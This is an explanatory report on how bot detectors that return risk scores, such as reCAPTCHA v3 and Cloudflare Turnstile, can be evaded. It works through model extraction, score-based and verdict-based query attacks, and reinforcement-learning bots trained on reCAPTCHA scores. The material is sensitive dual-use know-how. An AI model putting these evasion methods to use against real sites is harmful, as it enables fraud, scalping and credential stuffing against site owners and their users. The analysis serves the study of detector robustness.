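# Robustness of bot-detection classifiers that reveal risk scores to their clients

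## How bot-detection scores work and who sees them

A bot detector is a classifier that estimates whether a website visitor is a person or a bot, meaning a program that visits or uses the site automatically. Many site owners (the clients) rent a detector from another company (the vendor), which examines each visit and sends the client the result. Some vendors send only a pass or fail verdict. Others send a score, a number on a scale from almost certainly a bot to almost certainly a person, as Google does with reCAPTCHA v3. The client then chooses a threshold, and the site blocks visitors who score below it or asks them for more proof that they are human.

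The robustness of a bot-detection classifier is its ability to keep distinguishing bots from people when someone is trying to evade it. Vendors can make this harder by giving risk scores to their clients, because almost anyone can become a client. Someone who wants to get a bot past reCAPTCHA v3 can set up a site, send the bot there and read its score.

Websites have practical reasons to detect bots. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, in *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study*, point to ticket sales, reservations and account creation, where bots would otherwise take most of what is available because they are faster than any group of people. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, add fraud, large-scale copying of content and credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords on one site after another). But many bots are useful. Search engines use them to index the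 web, and companies use them to monitor their own servers. Blocking all bots would also block a lot of traffic. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, reports that bots made 57.4% of the requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in the week to 5 June 2026.

For about two decades, sites checked for bots with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The earliest, from 1997 on, showed distorted text, which programs could read with more than 99% accuracy by 2014, according to Searles and colleagues. Google, which had bought the reCAPTCHA service in 2009, moved to street photographs in 2012 and then, in 2014, to a checkbox backed by behavioural analysis, with image puzzles in reserve. Bots had beaten that combination too by 2016. The puzzles also bothered users, and 40% of the participants whom Searles and colleagues surveyed found the image kind annoying. On 29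 October 2018 Google launched reCAPTCHA v3, which has no puzzle. Liu (2018), in *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3*, gave the company's three reasons. Sites could check visitors without interrupting them. Detection would improve, because a check that nobody notices can run on many pages and pick up an attacker's pattern across them. Site owners, who previously had little say in when a puzzle appeared, could decide what to do about a suspicious visit.

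### One check, from page to score

Suppose a bookshop protects its login page with reCAPTCHA v3. When the owner registered the site, Google issued a site key, which is included in the page's code where anyone can read it, and a secret key, which stays on the shop's server.

When a visitor opens the page, the browser uses the site key to load Google's script, which starts collecting signals. When the visitor presses the login button, the script asks Google for an assessment and labels the request with the name of the action, here a login. Google sends a token back to the browser, which forwards it to the shop's server with the login form. Google Cloud, which now runs the product, describes the token as encrypted, so the browser can pass it on but cannot read it. Google returns the score only after the server sends it the token and the secret key. According to Google's developer guide, *reCAPTCHA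 v3*, a score of 1.0 means the visit is very likely good, and 0.0 means it is very likely a bot. In the same reply, Google reports whether the token was valid, which action it belonged to, and when and on which site the check took place.

According to Google's *Verifying the user's response*, a token expires after two minutes and works only once, which prevents a bot from reusing a good one. Google also tells clients to check that the action in the reply matches the one they expected, since a mismatch suggests that an attacker has falsified the action.

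The visitor never sees the score. The login goes through, or fails, or the shop asks for a code by email, and the visitor can only guess why. (Google's documentation confusingly uses "client" for the visitor's browser or app. The client in the sense used here, the site owner, does see the score.)

Hiding scores from visitors does little when the visitor is also the client. Registration is open, and Google Cloud's free tier covers 10,000 assessments per calendar month without a billing account. (Rijo gives one million, which does not match Google's current billing page.) Anyone with a website can therefore read the scores for their own visits or their own bot's visits, and researchers have used such scores to train bots.

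Scores from a private test site are an imperfect guide to scores elsewhere, because reCAPTCHA learns from the real traffic on each site. A bot that scores 0.9 on its owner's empty page might score differently on a busy shop's site. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* warns that scores on a test version of a site, or in the first seven days after installation, may differ from the long-term ones. The service also has a code to mark assessments from sites with too little traffic for a good judgement.

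### Levels, thresholds and errors

Google describes the reCAPTCHA v3 score as having eleven levels from 0.0 to 1.0, although Ousat and colleagues call it continuous. Clients without a billing account receive only four levels (0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9). Adding a billing account triggers an automatic security review, after which all eleven become available. Google Cloud's free tier, Essentials, likewise provides four levels, while Premium and Enterprise provide eleven.

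The finer scale is cheap to get. Google moves a project to Premium when its owner turns on billing, and the first 10,000 assessments a month remain free. Getting access used to take more effort, at least for phone apps. When Google extended the eleven levels to them in February 2024, Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* told developers to ask the sales team for access. Paying clients also receive reason codes, which are short labels for the reasons behind a score, such as unusually heavy traffic from one source or behaviour that matches an automated agent. Enterprise clients get a longer list of these codes. The free tier in effect gives a rounded version of the same score, and the rounding may or may not hamper an attacker.

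The default threshold is 0.5. On the four-level scale, this separates scores of 0.1 and 0.3 from scores of 0.7 and 0.9, so moving the threshold to 0.4 or 0.6 changes nothing. Google advises new clients to run the detector without acting on it at first, then choose a threshold based on how their own traffic scores. Some clients will not have a single threshold. Liu suggested that sites could also combine the score with information Google lacks, such as a customer's purchase history, or feed it into their own fraud model.

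At any threshold the client chooses, the detector will block some people (false positives) and admit some bots (false negatives). Suppose a site gets 10,000 visits, 2,000 of them by bots, and its threshold blocks 90% of the bots and 3% of the people. The site blocks 1,800 bots and 240 people, and 200 bots get in. The evasion rate, the share of bot attempts that the detector lets through, is 10%. A stricter threshold would lower that rate but block more people.

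The effect of the 3% false-positive rate depends on how many of the visits come from bots. On a site where bots make only 200 of the 10,000 visits, the same detector would stop 90% of the bots and 3% of the people, or 180 bots and 294 people, so most of the visitors it turns away would be real. Two clients with the same detector and threshold can therefore reasonably reach opposite opinions of the product. This is one reason Google advises clients to act behind the scenes instead of blocking visitors. For example, a low score at login might lead to an email check, and a low score on a comment might send it to a moderator. A false positive then delays a person, but the site keeps the customer.

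The evasion rate for a detector that returns scores depends on the score required to pass. When Ousat and colleagues tested services that pass bot checks for a fee, they counted a reCAPTCHA v3 token as a success only if its score exceeded 0.5. If a client had required a score above 0.8, the same tokens would have had an equal or lower success rate.

Google replaces its models often, sometimes within weeks, and clients' thresholds would be of little use if the meaning of a score changed each time. *How Google Cloud Fraud Defense Leverages AI/ML to Protect The Internet* (Roy, 2026) describes the detector as an ensemble, many models whose outputs feed into one another, with a final calibration step that adjusts the combined score before the client receives it. A client who acts at 0.3 should see about the same rate of false positives before and after an update. Roy, a Google engineer, gives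 no measurements of how well this works. The release notes suggest that calibration came later to phone apps, since Google asked app developers in January 2026 to review their thresholds after an update.

### Vendors that return a number and vendors that return a verdict

Cloudflare sells both kinds of product. It carries its clients' website traffic over its own network, so it can score a request without the token exchange that reCAPTCHA needs. Its bot score runs from 1 to 99, again with low numbers for bots. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* explains that a score of 1 comes from pattern matching against known malicious software, while most scores from 2 to 99 come from a machine-learning model's estimate of the probability that a person sent the request. Cloudflare labels scores of 2 to 29 "likely automated" and 30 to 99 "likely human".

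Cloudflare's other product, Turnstile, looks much more like reCAPTCHA v3 from the outside. A script runs on the page, the browser receives a token, and the client's server sends the token to Cloudflare with a secret key. Unlike reCAPTCHA v3's reply, the one described in Cloudflare's *Validate the token* contains no score. Its central field is "success", which is either true or false, and it also includes the time, the site and the action.

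| Product | What the client receives | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, Essentials tier | One of 4 scores (0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9) | Anyone, without a billing account |
| reCAPTCHA, Premium and Enterprise tiers | One of 11 scores from 0.0 to 1.0, with reason codes | Clients with a billing account |
| Cloudflare bot score | A score from 1 to 99 | Enterprise clients with Bot Management |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | Pass or fail | Any site, free of charge |

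Cloudflare restricts access to its bot scores more than Google does. Clients on Cloudflare's cheaper Pro plan see their bot traffic in broad groups, but the score itself requires an Enterprise plan with the Bot Management product, according to Cloudflare's *cf.bot_management.score*. Cloudflare's Turnstile is open to everybody but returns only a verdict. Google gives all reCAPTCHA clients a score. Someone who signs up for Turnstile to test a bot can therefore learn only whether it passed, while someone using reCAPTCHA's free tier can also learn roughly by how much.

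### What Fraud Defense changed

On 22 April 2026, Google made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product called Google Cloud Fraud Defense. Little changed for existing clients that day. In *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, Zhen (2026) promised that site keys, integrations and prices would stay the same. Clients also still send a token and receive a score. Ousat and colleagues ran their tests before the change but consider their findings applicable to the renamed service.

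The additions mostly concern browser agents, programs in which a language model operates a web browser to carry out a task. A dashboard available since July 2026 separates agents with a verified identity from suspected agents. The Policy Engine, also new, is in preview and open only to clients with billing enabled. According to Google Cloud's *Set up Policy Engine with a Universal key*, the client writes rules about scores, network addresses or agent identities, and Fraud Defense itself shows a puzzle to any visitor who meets the conditions. Fraud Defense also has a new puzzle, a QR code meant to get a human involved.

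Google Cloud's *reCAPTCHA keys overview* still lists a type of key that returns scores and never shows a challenge, but since October 2025 clients have also been able to choose keys that show a puzzle whenever the score falls below a set threshold. Visitors to a site with such a key still do not see the score, but they can infer from a puzzle that it fell below the threshold. The product's purpose has also shifted. Zhen describes AI shopping assistants as customers whom a shop may want to let in, so knowing that a visitor is probably a bot is no longer enough to decide whether the visit is welcome.

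### What goes into a score

Bot-detection scores use two kinds of signals. Behavioural signals describe what a visitor does during the visit, such as mouse movement, typing speed and the pause before pressing a button. Identity signals include the visitor's browser, network address, cookies and account history. Filling in a form at an unnaturally even pace is suspicious behaviour. A visitor who types like a human still looks suspicious if their network address sent spam last week.

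Google uses signals about both a visitor's identity and their behaviour. Roy mentions models that assess the reputation of identifiers, models that examine how a visitor interacts with the page, and models that look at the device. Earlier research on reCAPTCHA v2, which Searles and colleagues summarise, found that Google tracked cookies, browsing history, screen resolution and several other properties of the browser, as well as mouse movements. Most of these signals relate to identity.

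The distinction matters to an attacker because a bot has to generate mouse movements on every visit but can reuse a cookie or an account. Behaviour and identity signals do overlap, since Roy describes slower models that study a visitor's behaviour over several sessions and build a long-term reputation, which can become part of the visitor's identity. Google does not publish how much weight each kind of signal carries, so outsiders have to infer it from experiments.

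### How many sites use scores

Ousat and colleagues also tried to load the landing pages of the 500,000 most popular sites in a February 2026 Google dataset. They succeeded with 350,174 and searched the code for traces of reCAPTCHA v2, reCAPTCHA v3, Turnstile and hCaptcha (a rival puzzle service). They found at least one of the four on 35,786 pages, about one in ten. Of those, 24,073 had reCAPTCHA v3, 8,908 had reCAPTCHA v2, 1,642 had Turnstile and 1,164 had hCaptcha.

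These totals are a lower bound. Sites tend to put bot checks on login, registration and checkout pages, which the crawl did not visit, and some load the check only after the visitor has clicked something or accepted cookies. Ousat and colleagues trust the ratios between the services more than the totals, but the ratios may also be off, because a crawl of landing pages probably favours reCAPTCHA v3. Google encourages clients to run v3 in the background of ordinary pages, whereas a puzzle belongs next to a form. A count by Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping services, gives reCAPTCHA in all its versions 49.4% of deployments and Turnstile 39.4%, compared with 5% for Turnstile in the crawl. Zyte's sample and methods differ, so it is unclear which figure is more accurate, but reCAPTCHA comes first in both counts.

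The crawl also did not measure what the sites do with the scores. It only detected the script on the page, and a client who follows Google's advice for beginners will run the script and receive scores for some time before blocking anybody.

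## What a score tells an attacker that a pass or fail does not

For about twenty years, researchers have studied how much a person can learn about a classifier by sending it inputs and observing the outputs, mostly using spam filters, image classifiers and small models trained on tabular data. Their results are relevant to bot detection because they have often measured the difference between receiving a score, as reCAPTCHA v3 returns, and receiving only a pass or fail, as Turnstile returns.

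### Four levels of access

An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier, meaning its code and parameters, can run a copy on their own computer, calculate which change to an input would raise the score fastest, and keep trying without the vendor noticing. Vendors of bot detectors keep their models secret, so attackers normally face a black box. They can see its inputs and outputs but not its workings. Each input they submit to see the output is a query.

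*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) divides black-box attacks by what a query returns to the attacker. Score-based attacks use the classifier's score, while decision-based attacks use only the pass or fail result.

Many attackers do not get a clear verdict. Someone who sends a bot to another company's shop may see the order go through and find the account blocked the next morning. They cannot tell which visit caused the block, or whether the bot detector was involved. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, classify attacks into three levels, from full knowledge down to bare verdicts, and leave out this fourth, where the attacker sees only indirect consequences. Attackers can still run experiments at this level. According to the trade site 150sec, spammers used to send thousands of variants of a message, each with its own invisible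 image. When a recipient opened one, the email program fetched the image from the spammer's server, which showed that this variant had got past the filter.

An attacker in this position can move up a level or two by testing the bot on a site of their own.

### Evasion and extraction

In evasion, the attacker gets a bot classified as a person without changing the classifier. Extraction is more ambitious because the attacker tries to reconstruct the classifier, or a close copy of it, from its answers to queries. A copy helps with evasion because the attacker can test changes to the bot on it in private. *Security Theater* (2018) points out that the copy need not be good, since a linear approximation of a curved boundary is enough for an attacker who can make a great many attempts and accept that a large share will fail.

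Evading a classifier without first copying it can take far fewer queries. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, defined the problem precisely. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it accepts, and looks for the accepted input with the lowest cost. Cost is a weighted sum of the changes from the attacker's ideal input, where each weight is the cost of changing one feature. The problem has to include cost because getting accepted is easy if the attacker can change anything. A ticket bot could pass by browsing as slowly as a person, but it would then lose its advantage over people.

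*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) covers a broad family of classifiers, in which either the accepted or the blocked inputs form a convex region. An attacker can find an accepted input that differs nearly as little as possible from the one they want to send, and the number of queries this takes grows polynomially with the number of features. Reconstructing the whole boundary can take exponentially many queries.

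### A detector with three features

Suppose a bot detector looks at three features of a visit, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how irregular the typing is (x₁), how curved the mouse movements are (x₂), and how long a history the browser has with the vendor (x₃). It is a logistic model, which adds up the weighted features and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

z = 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₃ − 3

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

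The attacker knows the form of the model but not the three weights or the constant, so there are four unknowns. Because the squeezing is reversible, an exact score reveals z, which equals ln(score / (1 − score)). Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and four well-chosen queries are enough:

| Typing | Mouse | History | Score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.047 | −3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 |
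| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.119 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 |

The first row gives the constant, −3. Subtracting it from the z of each other row gives the weights 2, 1 and 4. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that this works for a logistic model with any number of features. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them. The attacker can send all the queries at once, because none depends on the answer to another.

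A bot with typing at 0.2, mouse at 0.3 and history at 0.1 has a z of −1.9 and a score of 0.13. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to z = 0, so the bot must raise z by 1.9. It could do this by raising history to 0.575. But if a unit of history costs 5 and a unit of typing or mouse movement costs 1, that would cost about 2.4, while raising typing to 1 and mouse to 0.6 would also reach the threshold and cost 1.1. The attacker can work this out without another query.

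With verdicts only, the attacker has to search for the boundary between pass and fail, which Lowd and Meek do with line searches. If typing and mouse are both 0, a visit with a history of 0 fails and one with a history of 1 passes, so the boundary lies between them. A query at 0.5 fails, so the boundary is in the upper half, and each further query halves the remaining interval. Ten queries narrow it to less than a thousandth of the range, around 0.75. A second search with typing at 1 finds the boundary at a history of 0.25, and a third with mouse at 1 finds it at 0.5. Three points that do not lie on one line determine a plane, here 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₃ = 3. The attacker has used about 30 queries, compared with four when the classifier reveals scores.

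Attackers who see only verdicts also learn less about the classifier. Doubling all four parameters would leave the plane where it is, so an attacker cannot infer from verdicts how steeply the score rises on either side. The steepness doesn't matter for passing at this threshold, but if the next client uses a threshold of 0.7, the verdict-only attacker must search again, while one with exact scores can calculate the new boundary from the original four queries.

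Google's four-level score lies between these cases. Suppose the invented detector also reports only 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9, with the cuts at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Each reply then gives three verdicts, one for each cut. An attacker who knows the cuts can also recover the steepness. With typing and mouse at 0, the reported score changes from 0.1 to 0.3 at a history of 0.403 and from 0.3 to 0.7 at 0.75. Between those points z rises by 1.386, or 4 per unit of history, which is the missing weight. The attacker needs about ten queries beyond the original 30 to complete the copy.

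Tramèr and colleagues tested extraction with and without scores on models they had trained on public data sets, such as a census extract and a survey of how Americans like their steak. Without scores, they used Lowd and Meek's line searches on the simplest models. They also tried adaptive retraining, in which the attacker trains a rough copy on the first answers, queries the original model with inputs that the copy classifies with the least confidence, and trains the copy again.

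| Target model | Average queries with scores | Average queries with verdicts or labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, two classes | 41 (exact copy) | 2,050 (line searches), or 827 for a match on over 99% of inputs |
| Logistic, several classes | 260 (exact copy) | 26,000 for a match on over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | 5,410 for a match on over 99.9% | 108,200 for a match on about 99% |

The saving was between about 20-fold and 100-fold. The attacks with scores also worked on commercial services. Tramèr and colleagues tested them on their own models in their own accounts, and copied a digit-recognition model hosted by Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds, for seven cents.

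A large bot detector such as Google's, which is an ensemble, is unlikely to be that simple. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that ensembles would resist extraction better, because an attacker might get only a coarse approximation, but they did not test any. They added that attackers might still be able to evade an ensemble.

### Searching with scores

An attacker can use a model's scores without knowing its form or copying it. They can estimate the slope by finite differences, changing one feature at a time and measuring how the score changes. The bot in the example starts at 0.130. Raising each feature separately by 0.1 produces 0.154 for typing, 0.142 for mouse and 0.182 for history. Dividing each gain by 0.1 gives estimated slopes of about 0.24, 0.12 and 0.52, close to the 2 : 1 : 4 proportion of the true weights. The attacker moves the bot in the direction of steepest improvement, measures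 again, and repeats until it passes.

All four of those visits would have failed a threshold of 0.5, so a verdict-only detector would have returned the same answer each time. The four-level score would also have stayed at 0.1, because the steps were too small to change it. But a larger step that raised typing from 0.2 to 0.6 would have raised the four-level score to 0.3, so the attacker could have learned that the change helped even though the visit still failed.

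Measuring one feature at a time is impractical for images, which may have some 150,000 inputs. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, therefore changed all the pixels at once in random directions. For each direction u, they added a little of it to the image x, subtracted the same amount from the original, and compared the two scores. Averaging over n directions gives an estimate of the slope:

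slope ≈ (1 / 2nσ) × Σ [score(x + σu) − score(x − σu)] × u

Here σ is the step size. Directions that raise the score count positively and those that lower it count negatively, so the useful parts accumulate and the rest tends to cancel. Ilyas and colleagues needed between a hundredth and a thousandth as many queries as earlier work that estimated the slope pixel by pixel.

Other attackers make random changes without using the slope, keeping each change that improves the score and undoing the rest. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) describes SimBA, a well-known method of this kind, which accepts any change that makes the correct label less probable. Against a bot detector, an attacker using this method would keep any change that makes the bot look slightly more human.

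### Searching with verdicts

A pass-or-fail verdict changes only at the classifier's decision boundary, so an attacker without scores has to work there. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first method to work on large image classifiers using verdicts alone. To make a picture of a cat pass for a dog, the attacker starts with a picture of a dog and gradually turns it into the cat. At each step they make a small random change, move slightly closer to the cat picture, and request a verdict. They keep the change if the classifier still labels the picture a dog and discard it otherwise, so the picture moves along the boundary without crossing it. In one of the paper's examples, people would clearly have recognised a cat after about 10,000 queries, but the classifier still labelled the picture a Dalmatian.

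Brendel and colleagues needed about 1.2 million queries per image to minimize the change, but far fewer to make it almost invisible. They also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognizes brands and one that recognizes celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the researchers withheld them from their program. The attack still succeeded, although most of the altered images needed larger changes than in the laboratory and some had slightly visible noise.

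An attacker can also use a series of verdicts in place of a score. Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to an image many times and counted how often the desired label came up. An image well inside the desired region keeps its label under most of the noise, while one near the edge often loses it, so the share rises and falls much as a score would. Later methods use a distance instead. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* that the attacker picks a direction, finds the boundary along it by binary search, and then adjusts the direction to shorten the distance to the boundary. Because the vendor hides the score, the attacker needs several queries to measure each distance.

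Features that are either present or absent, such as a particular cookie, do not allow a line search, because there are no values between 0 and 1. Lowd and Meek proved that, for linear classifiers with only yes-or-no features, even determining which features matter can be computationally intractable. But if all changes count equally, an attacker can still find an accepted input with at most twice the minimum number of changes. They tested this on spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with an attacker who could add or remove words. In more than half of the successful runs, the disguised message needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum. With a vocabulary of 23,000 words, the median number of queries was 261,000 for one type of filter and 119,000 for another. With 1,000 randomly selected words, the medians fell to 23,000 and 9,000.

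### What hiding the score costs an attacker

Ilyas and colleagues tested attacks on an image classifier with different amounts of feedback. Each attack had to make the classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label while changing each pixel by no more than 5% of its range. With the scores for all labels, the median attack took 11,550 queries and 99.2% of attacks succeeded. With only the top label's score, the median was 49,624 queries and 93.6% succeeded. With no scores, the median was 2.7 million queries, more than 200 times as many as with all the scores, and 90% succeeded.

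That number is out of date. The early boundary walks were inefficient because they relied almost entirely on random samples and made little use of the results of earlier queries, according to *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025). Using only verdicts and the same 5% limit, Liu and colleagues fooled an image classifier on 62% to 66% of 200 test images within 100 queries per image, depending on the variant of their method, and on 90% to 92% within 500. They typically needed 10 to 20 queries to fool commercial image-labelling services from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga.

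The drop from 2.7 million to a few hundred overstates the progress, since Liu and colleagues accepted any wrong label. An image classifier with a thousand labels can be wrong in 999 ways, whereas a bot detector can be wrong about a bot in only one. Their method also uses known statistics of natural images to choose a good starting direction before the first query, and the method of Ma and colleagues saves queries by using similar classifiers that the attacker already has. It is not clear what someone attacking a bot detector would use instead. Liu and colleagues also compared their method only with other verdict-based ones, so their results do not show how many queries a score would still save today.

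The evidence indicates that revealing scores lets attackers evade a classifier with fewer queries, but that hiding scores does not make evasion impossible. The size of the reduction is uncertain. It was a factor of about seven in the invented example, 20 to 100 in the extraction experiments and more than 200 in the comparison by Ilyas and colleagues, though better verdict-based methods have probably lowered the last figure. Whether adding noise to the score or watching for suspicious queries would change these results is a separate question.

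### From feature values to real visits

Almost all of these results assume that the attacker can submit any input. Someone attacking an image classifier can set every pixel, but a visitor to a website cannot directly submit feature values such as "typing 0, mouse 0, history 1". The detector derives these values from the visit, using rules that the vendor keeps secret. Lowd and Meek themselves called the free choice of feature values an idealisation.

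An attacker may calculate exactly which features would pass and still have no way to construct a real object that has them. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Many objects may share the same features, and some combinations of features may correspond to no possible object. Features also change together. A bot that types more slowly spends longer on the page, and one that deletes its cookies loses several kinds of history at once. In the worked example, an attacker who could not change typing without also changing mouse movement would no longer get the four clean equations.

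This is a serious obstacle to extraction, though Tramèr and colleagues overcame a mild version of it. Amazon's service converted raw inputs into features before applying the model, and did not fully document how. The researchers found the conversion rules by varying one input at a time and watching for jumps in the output. But the conversion was simple, and the service accepted queries with most of the inputs missing. This method is much harder to use on a bot detector that combines mouse movements with the reputation of a network address.

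An attacker who sees scores needs less control over the bot's visits than one who sees only pass or fail. The attacker can ignore the features and compare two real visits, one in which the bot paused before clicking and one in which it did not. If the visit with the pause scores higher, the pause helped, whatever the detector measured. Researchers who train bots by reinforcement learning rely on the same kind of comparison. Features that the attacker cannot change stay the same in both visits, which leaves fewer things to try. With only pass or fail, the attacker has to place visits close to the decision boundary on purpose, and two visits by the same bot may differ by more than the distance the attacker is trying to measure.

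The number of queries is also a weaker guide to an attack's difficulty when every query is a visit. Amazon answered each query in about a tenth of a second. If a plausible visit takes 20 seconds, the score-based attack by Ilyas and colleagues, which used 11,550 queries, would keep one browser busy for 64 hours and exceed reCAPTCHA's free monthly allowance of 10,000 assessments. Their attack without scores used 2.7 million queries, which would take 625 days. Using more browsers would be faster, but each would need a believable identity. Random queries may also stand out. *Adversarial Learning* (2017), a review with the same title as Lowd and Meek's paper, argues that a defender should easily recognise the random inputs used by Tramèr and colleagues, even if the attacker spread them over many machines with ten queries each.

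Failed visits can cost more than successful ones. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should count them separately, because a blocked query may lead to a suspended account or a blacklisted network address. They write the total cost as

cost = (all queries × base price) + (blocked queries × penalty)

and found that at least half of the queries in the verdict-based attacks they examined ended in a block. One efficient method took 328 queries, of which 244 were blocked. Attackers can trade one kind of query for the other. To find the boundary in the example to within a thousandth, binary search takes ten visits, any of which may fail. An attacker who can afford only two failures can start from the passing end and approach in careful steps, which takes up to 45 visits. Debenedetti and colleagues applied this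 idea to existing attacks and cut the blocked queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, in some cases at the price of hundreds of times more accepted ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) balances the two prices directly and reports savings of up to 40% in some settings. Even so, *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) considers a few hundred blocked queries plenty to alert a defender.

A private test site weakens that argument. The attacker is the client there and can let every visit through, however low its score, so failures have no immediate penalty. This applies to both Turnstile and reCAPTCHA. But the vendor still sees every visit and may keep a record of it.

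Google's detector is also harder to attack because it builds up a reputation for visitors over several sessions. An image classifier, by contrast, gives the same answer to the same image however many times it is queried. Suppose each visit to the invented detector lowers the z of every later visit by 0.5. The attacker sends the same four queries as before and now obtains −3, −1.5, −3 and −0.5. Solving the equations gives weights of 1.5, 0 and 2.5 instead of 2, 1 and 4, so the attacker wrongly concludes that mouse movement has no effect. Repeating the first query would reveal the drift, but the extra visit would lower z further.

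Using a fresh browser for every visit would avoid the drift in this example, but it would also fix the history feature at 0. Even with typing and mouse movement both at their maximum, z would then be only 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. The bot's score would be 0.5, which passes if the client uses the default threshold but fails if the client has set it to 0.6.

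## Training a program on the score to imitate a person

An attacker can search by hand for a visit that passes, changing one thing about the bot at a time and reading the score. Reinforcement learning automates this search and extends it to long sequences of actions. A program tries many ways of behaving, receives a score after each attempt, and gradually does more of whatever led to high scores. reCAPTCHA v3 returns such a score for every visit. Researchers tested trained programs against it in 2019 and 2022, and in 2025 against Cloudflare's Turnstile, which returns only a verdict, not a score.

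### Actions, reward and policy

In each situation, the program chooses among actions, such as moving the mouse left, waiting or pressing a key. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability. The reward is a number that measures how well an attempt went. The probabilities are more or less arbitrary at first, and training adjusts them to raise the average reward.

Suppose a bot has one decision to make, whether to pause before it clicks, and pauses on half of its visits. The detector uses the four-level scale. A visit without a pause always scores 0.1. A visit with a pause scores 0.1 half the time and 0.3 the other half, so it averages 0.2. If the probability of pausing is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), each round of training changes θ by

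k × p(1 − p) × (average score with a pause − average score without)

where k sets the size of the step. With k = 10, the first round adds 0.25 to θ and raises p from 50% to 56%. After ten rounds the bot pauses on 87% of its visits.

If the reward were the verdict, with a threshold of 0.5, all of these visits would get a reward of zero, so the bot would learn nothing and p would stay at 50% until some visits passed.

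In a realistic visit the bot makes hundreds of decisions and receives one score at the end, so it can't tell which decisions earned the score. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, deals with this bluntly. It estimates the direction of improvement as

average over visits of Σ R(t) × ∇ log π(a(t) | s(t))

Here π is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s at step t, and R is the reward that followed, with later rewards usually counting for less. After a visit that scored well, the algorithm makes every action in it more likely, including the useless ones. But useless actions turn up about as often in bad visits as in good ones, so their effects mostly cancel out over many visits. The method therefore needs many visits. It can also tolerate a noisy score, but then it needs even more.

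Training produces a policy that the attacker can reuse. Most attacks on image classifiers start over with each image. *Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning instead uses experience from past attacks to improve later ones. A bot with a trained policy can also vary its visits, because the policy gives probabilities for its actions, not a fixed script.

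### Moving a mouse across a grid

Akrout, Feriani and Akrout (2019), in *Hacking Google reCAPTCHA v3 using Reinforcement Learning*, reduced a visit to its mouse movements. They laid a grid over a web page and started the mouse at a random point near one of the top corners. The program could move up, down, left or right until it reached the reCAPTCHA button or ran out of moves. The limit was twice the length of the grid's diagonal, or about 283 moves on a 100-by-100 grid. Crossing that grid from corner to corner takes about 200 moves because the program could not move diagonally, so it had about 80 moves left for detours.

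reCAPTCHA returned a score at the end of each visit, and the researchers counted the visit as a success if the score was 0.9. The trained program succeeded in 97.4% of 1,000 runs on the 100 by 100 grid.

A 1000 by 1000 grid has a million positions instead of 10,000, too many for the researchers to train on directly. They divided it into blocks of 100 by 100 and moved the mouse through the blocks along the diagonal, using their existing policy in each one. The success rate was 96.7%, and it stayed above 90% at every size they tried. With 1,000 runs on each grid, chance can move either grid's success rate by about one percentage point, so the larger grid was not measurably harder.

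Step size made more difference. When each move covered ten pixels, the detector caught the program in more than 20% of runs. Akrout and colleagues suspected that the jumps looked unnatural. That is plausible, because a diagonal path made of ten-pixel steps has visible corners, while one made of one-pixel steps can pass for a smooth line.

Later authors have sometimes made the attack sound easier than the evidence supports. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) states that it required only 2,000 training data points, but in the original paper 2,000 is the batch size, the amount of experience used for each update of the policy. Akrout and colleagues do not report how many updates they made.

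### Objections to the 2019 result

Akrout and colleagues did not report how often an untrained program that moved the mouse in a straight line, or at random, would have scored 0.9 in the same browser. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the 97.4% is due to training.

The second part seems to have been large. In an early version of the experiment, every visit scored low, even when a person moved the mouse, because the browser showed signs of automation. The researchers had to change how they controlled the browser before any mouse movement could earn a high score. Nan Jiang, who studies CAPTCHAs at Bournemouth University, raised a related doubt in a WIRED article about the attack. Bournemouth University's *Dr Nan Jiang’s research is featured again on WIRED.co.uk* (2019) quotes Jiang as agreeing that machine learning could in theory beat any check based on behaviour alone. But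 Jiang added that reCAPTCHA also estimates how far it can trust a visitor, and that a visitor on its whitelist will pass "whatever you do".

The test with larger steps is the closest the paper comes to a baseline, since only the movement changed. Failures rose from 2.6% to more than 20%, so the movement mattered, and Jiang's remark can't be the whole explanation. Still, most of the jerky visits apparently passed. The experiment would also have counted a visit that scored 0.7 as a failure, although that visit would pass on any site that uses the default threshold of 0.5.

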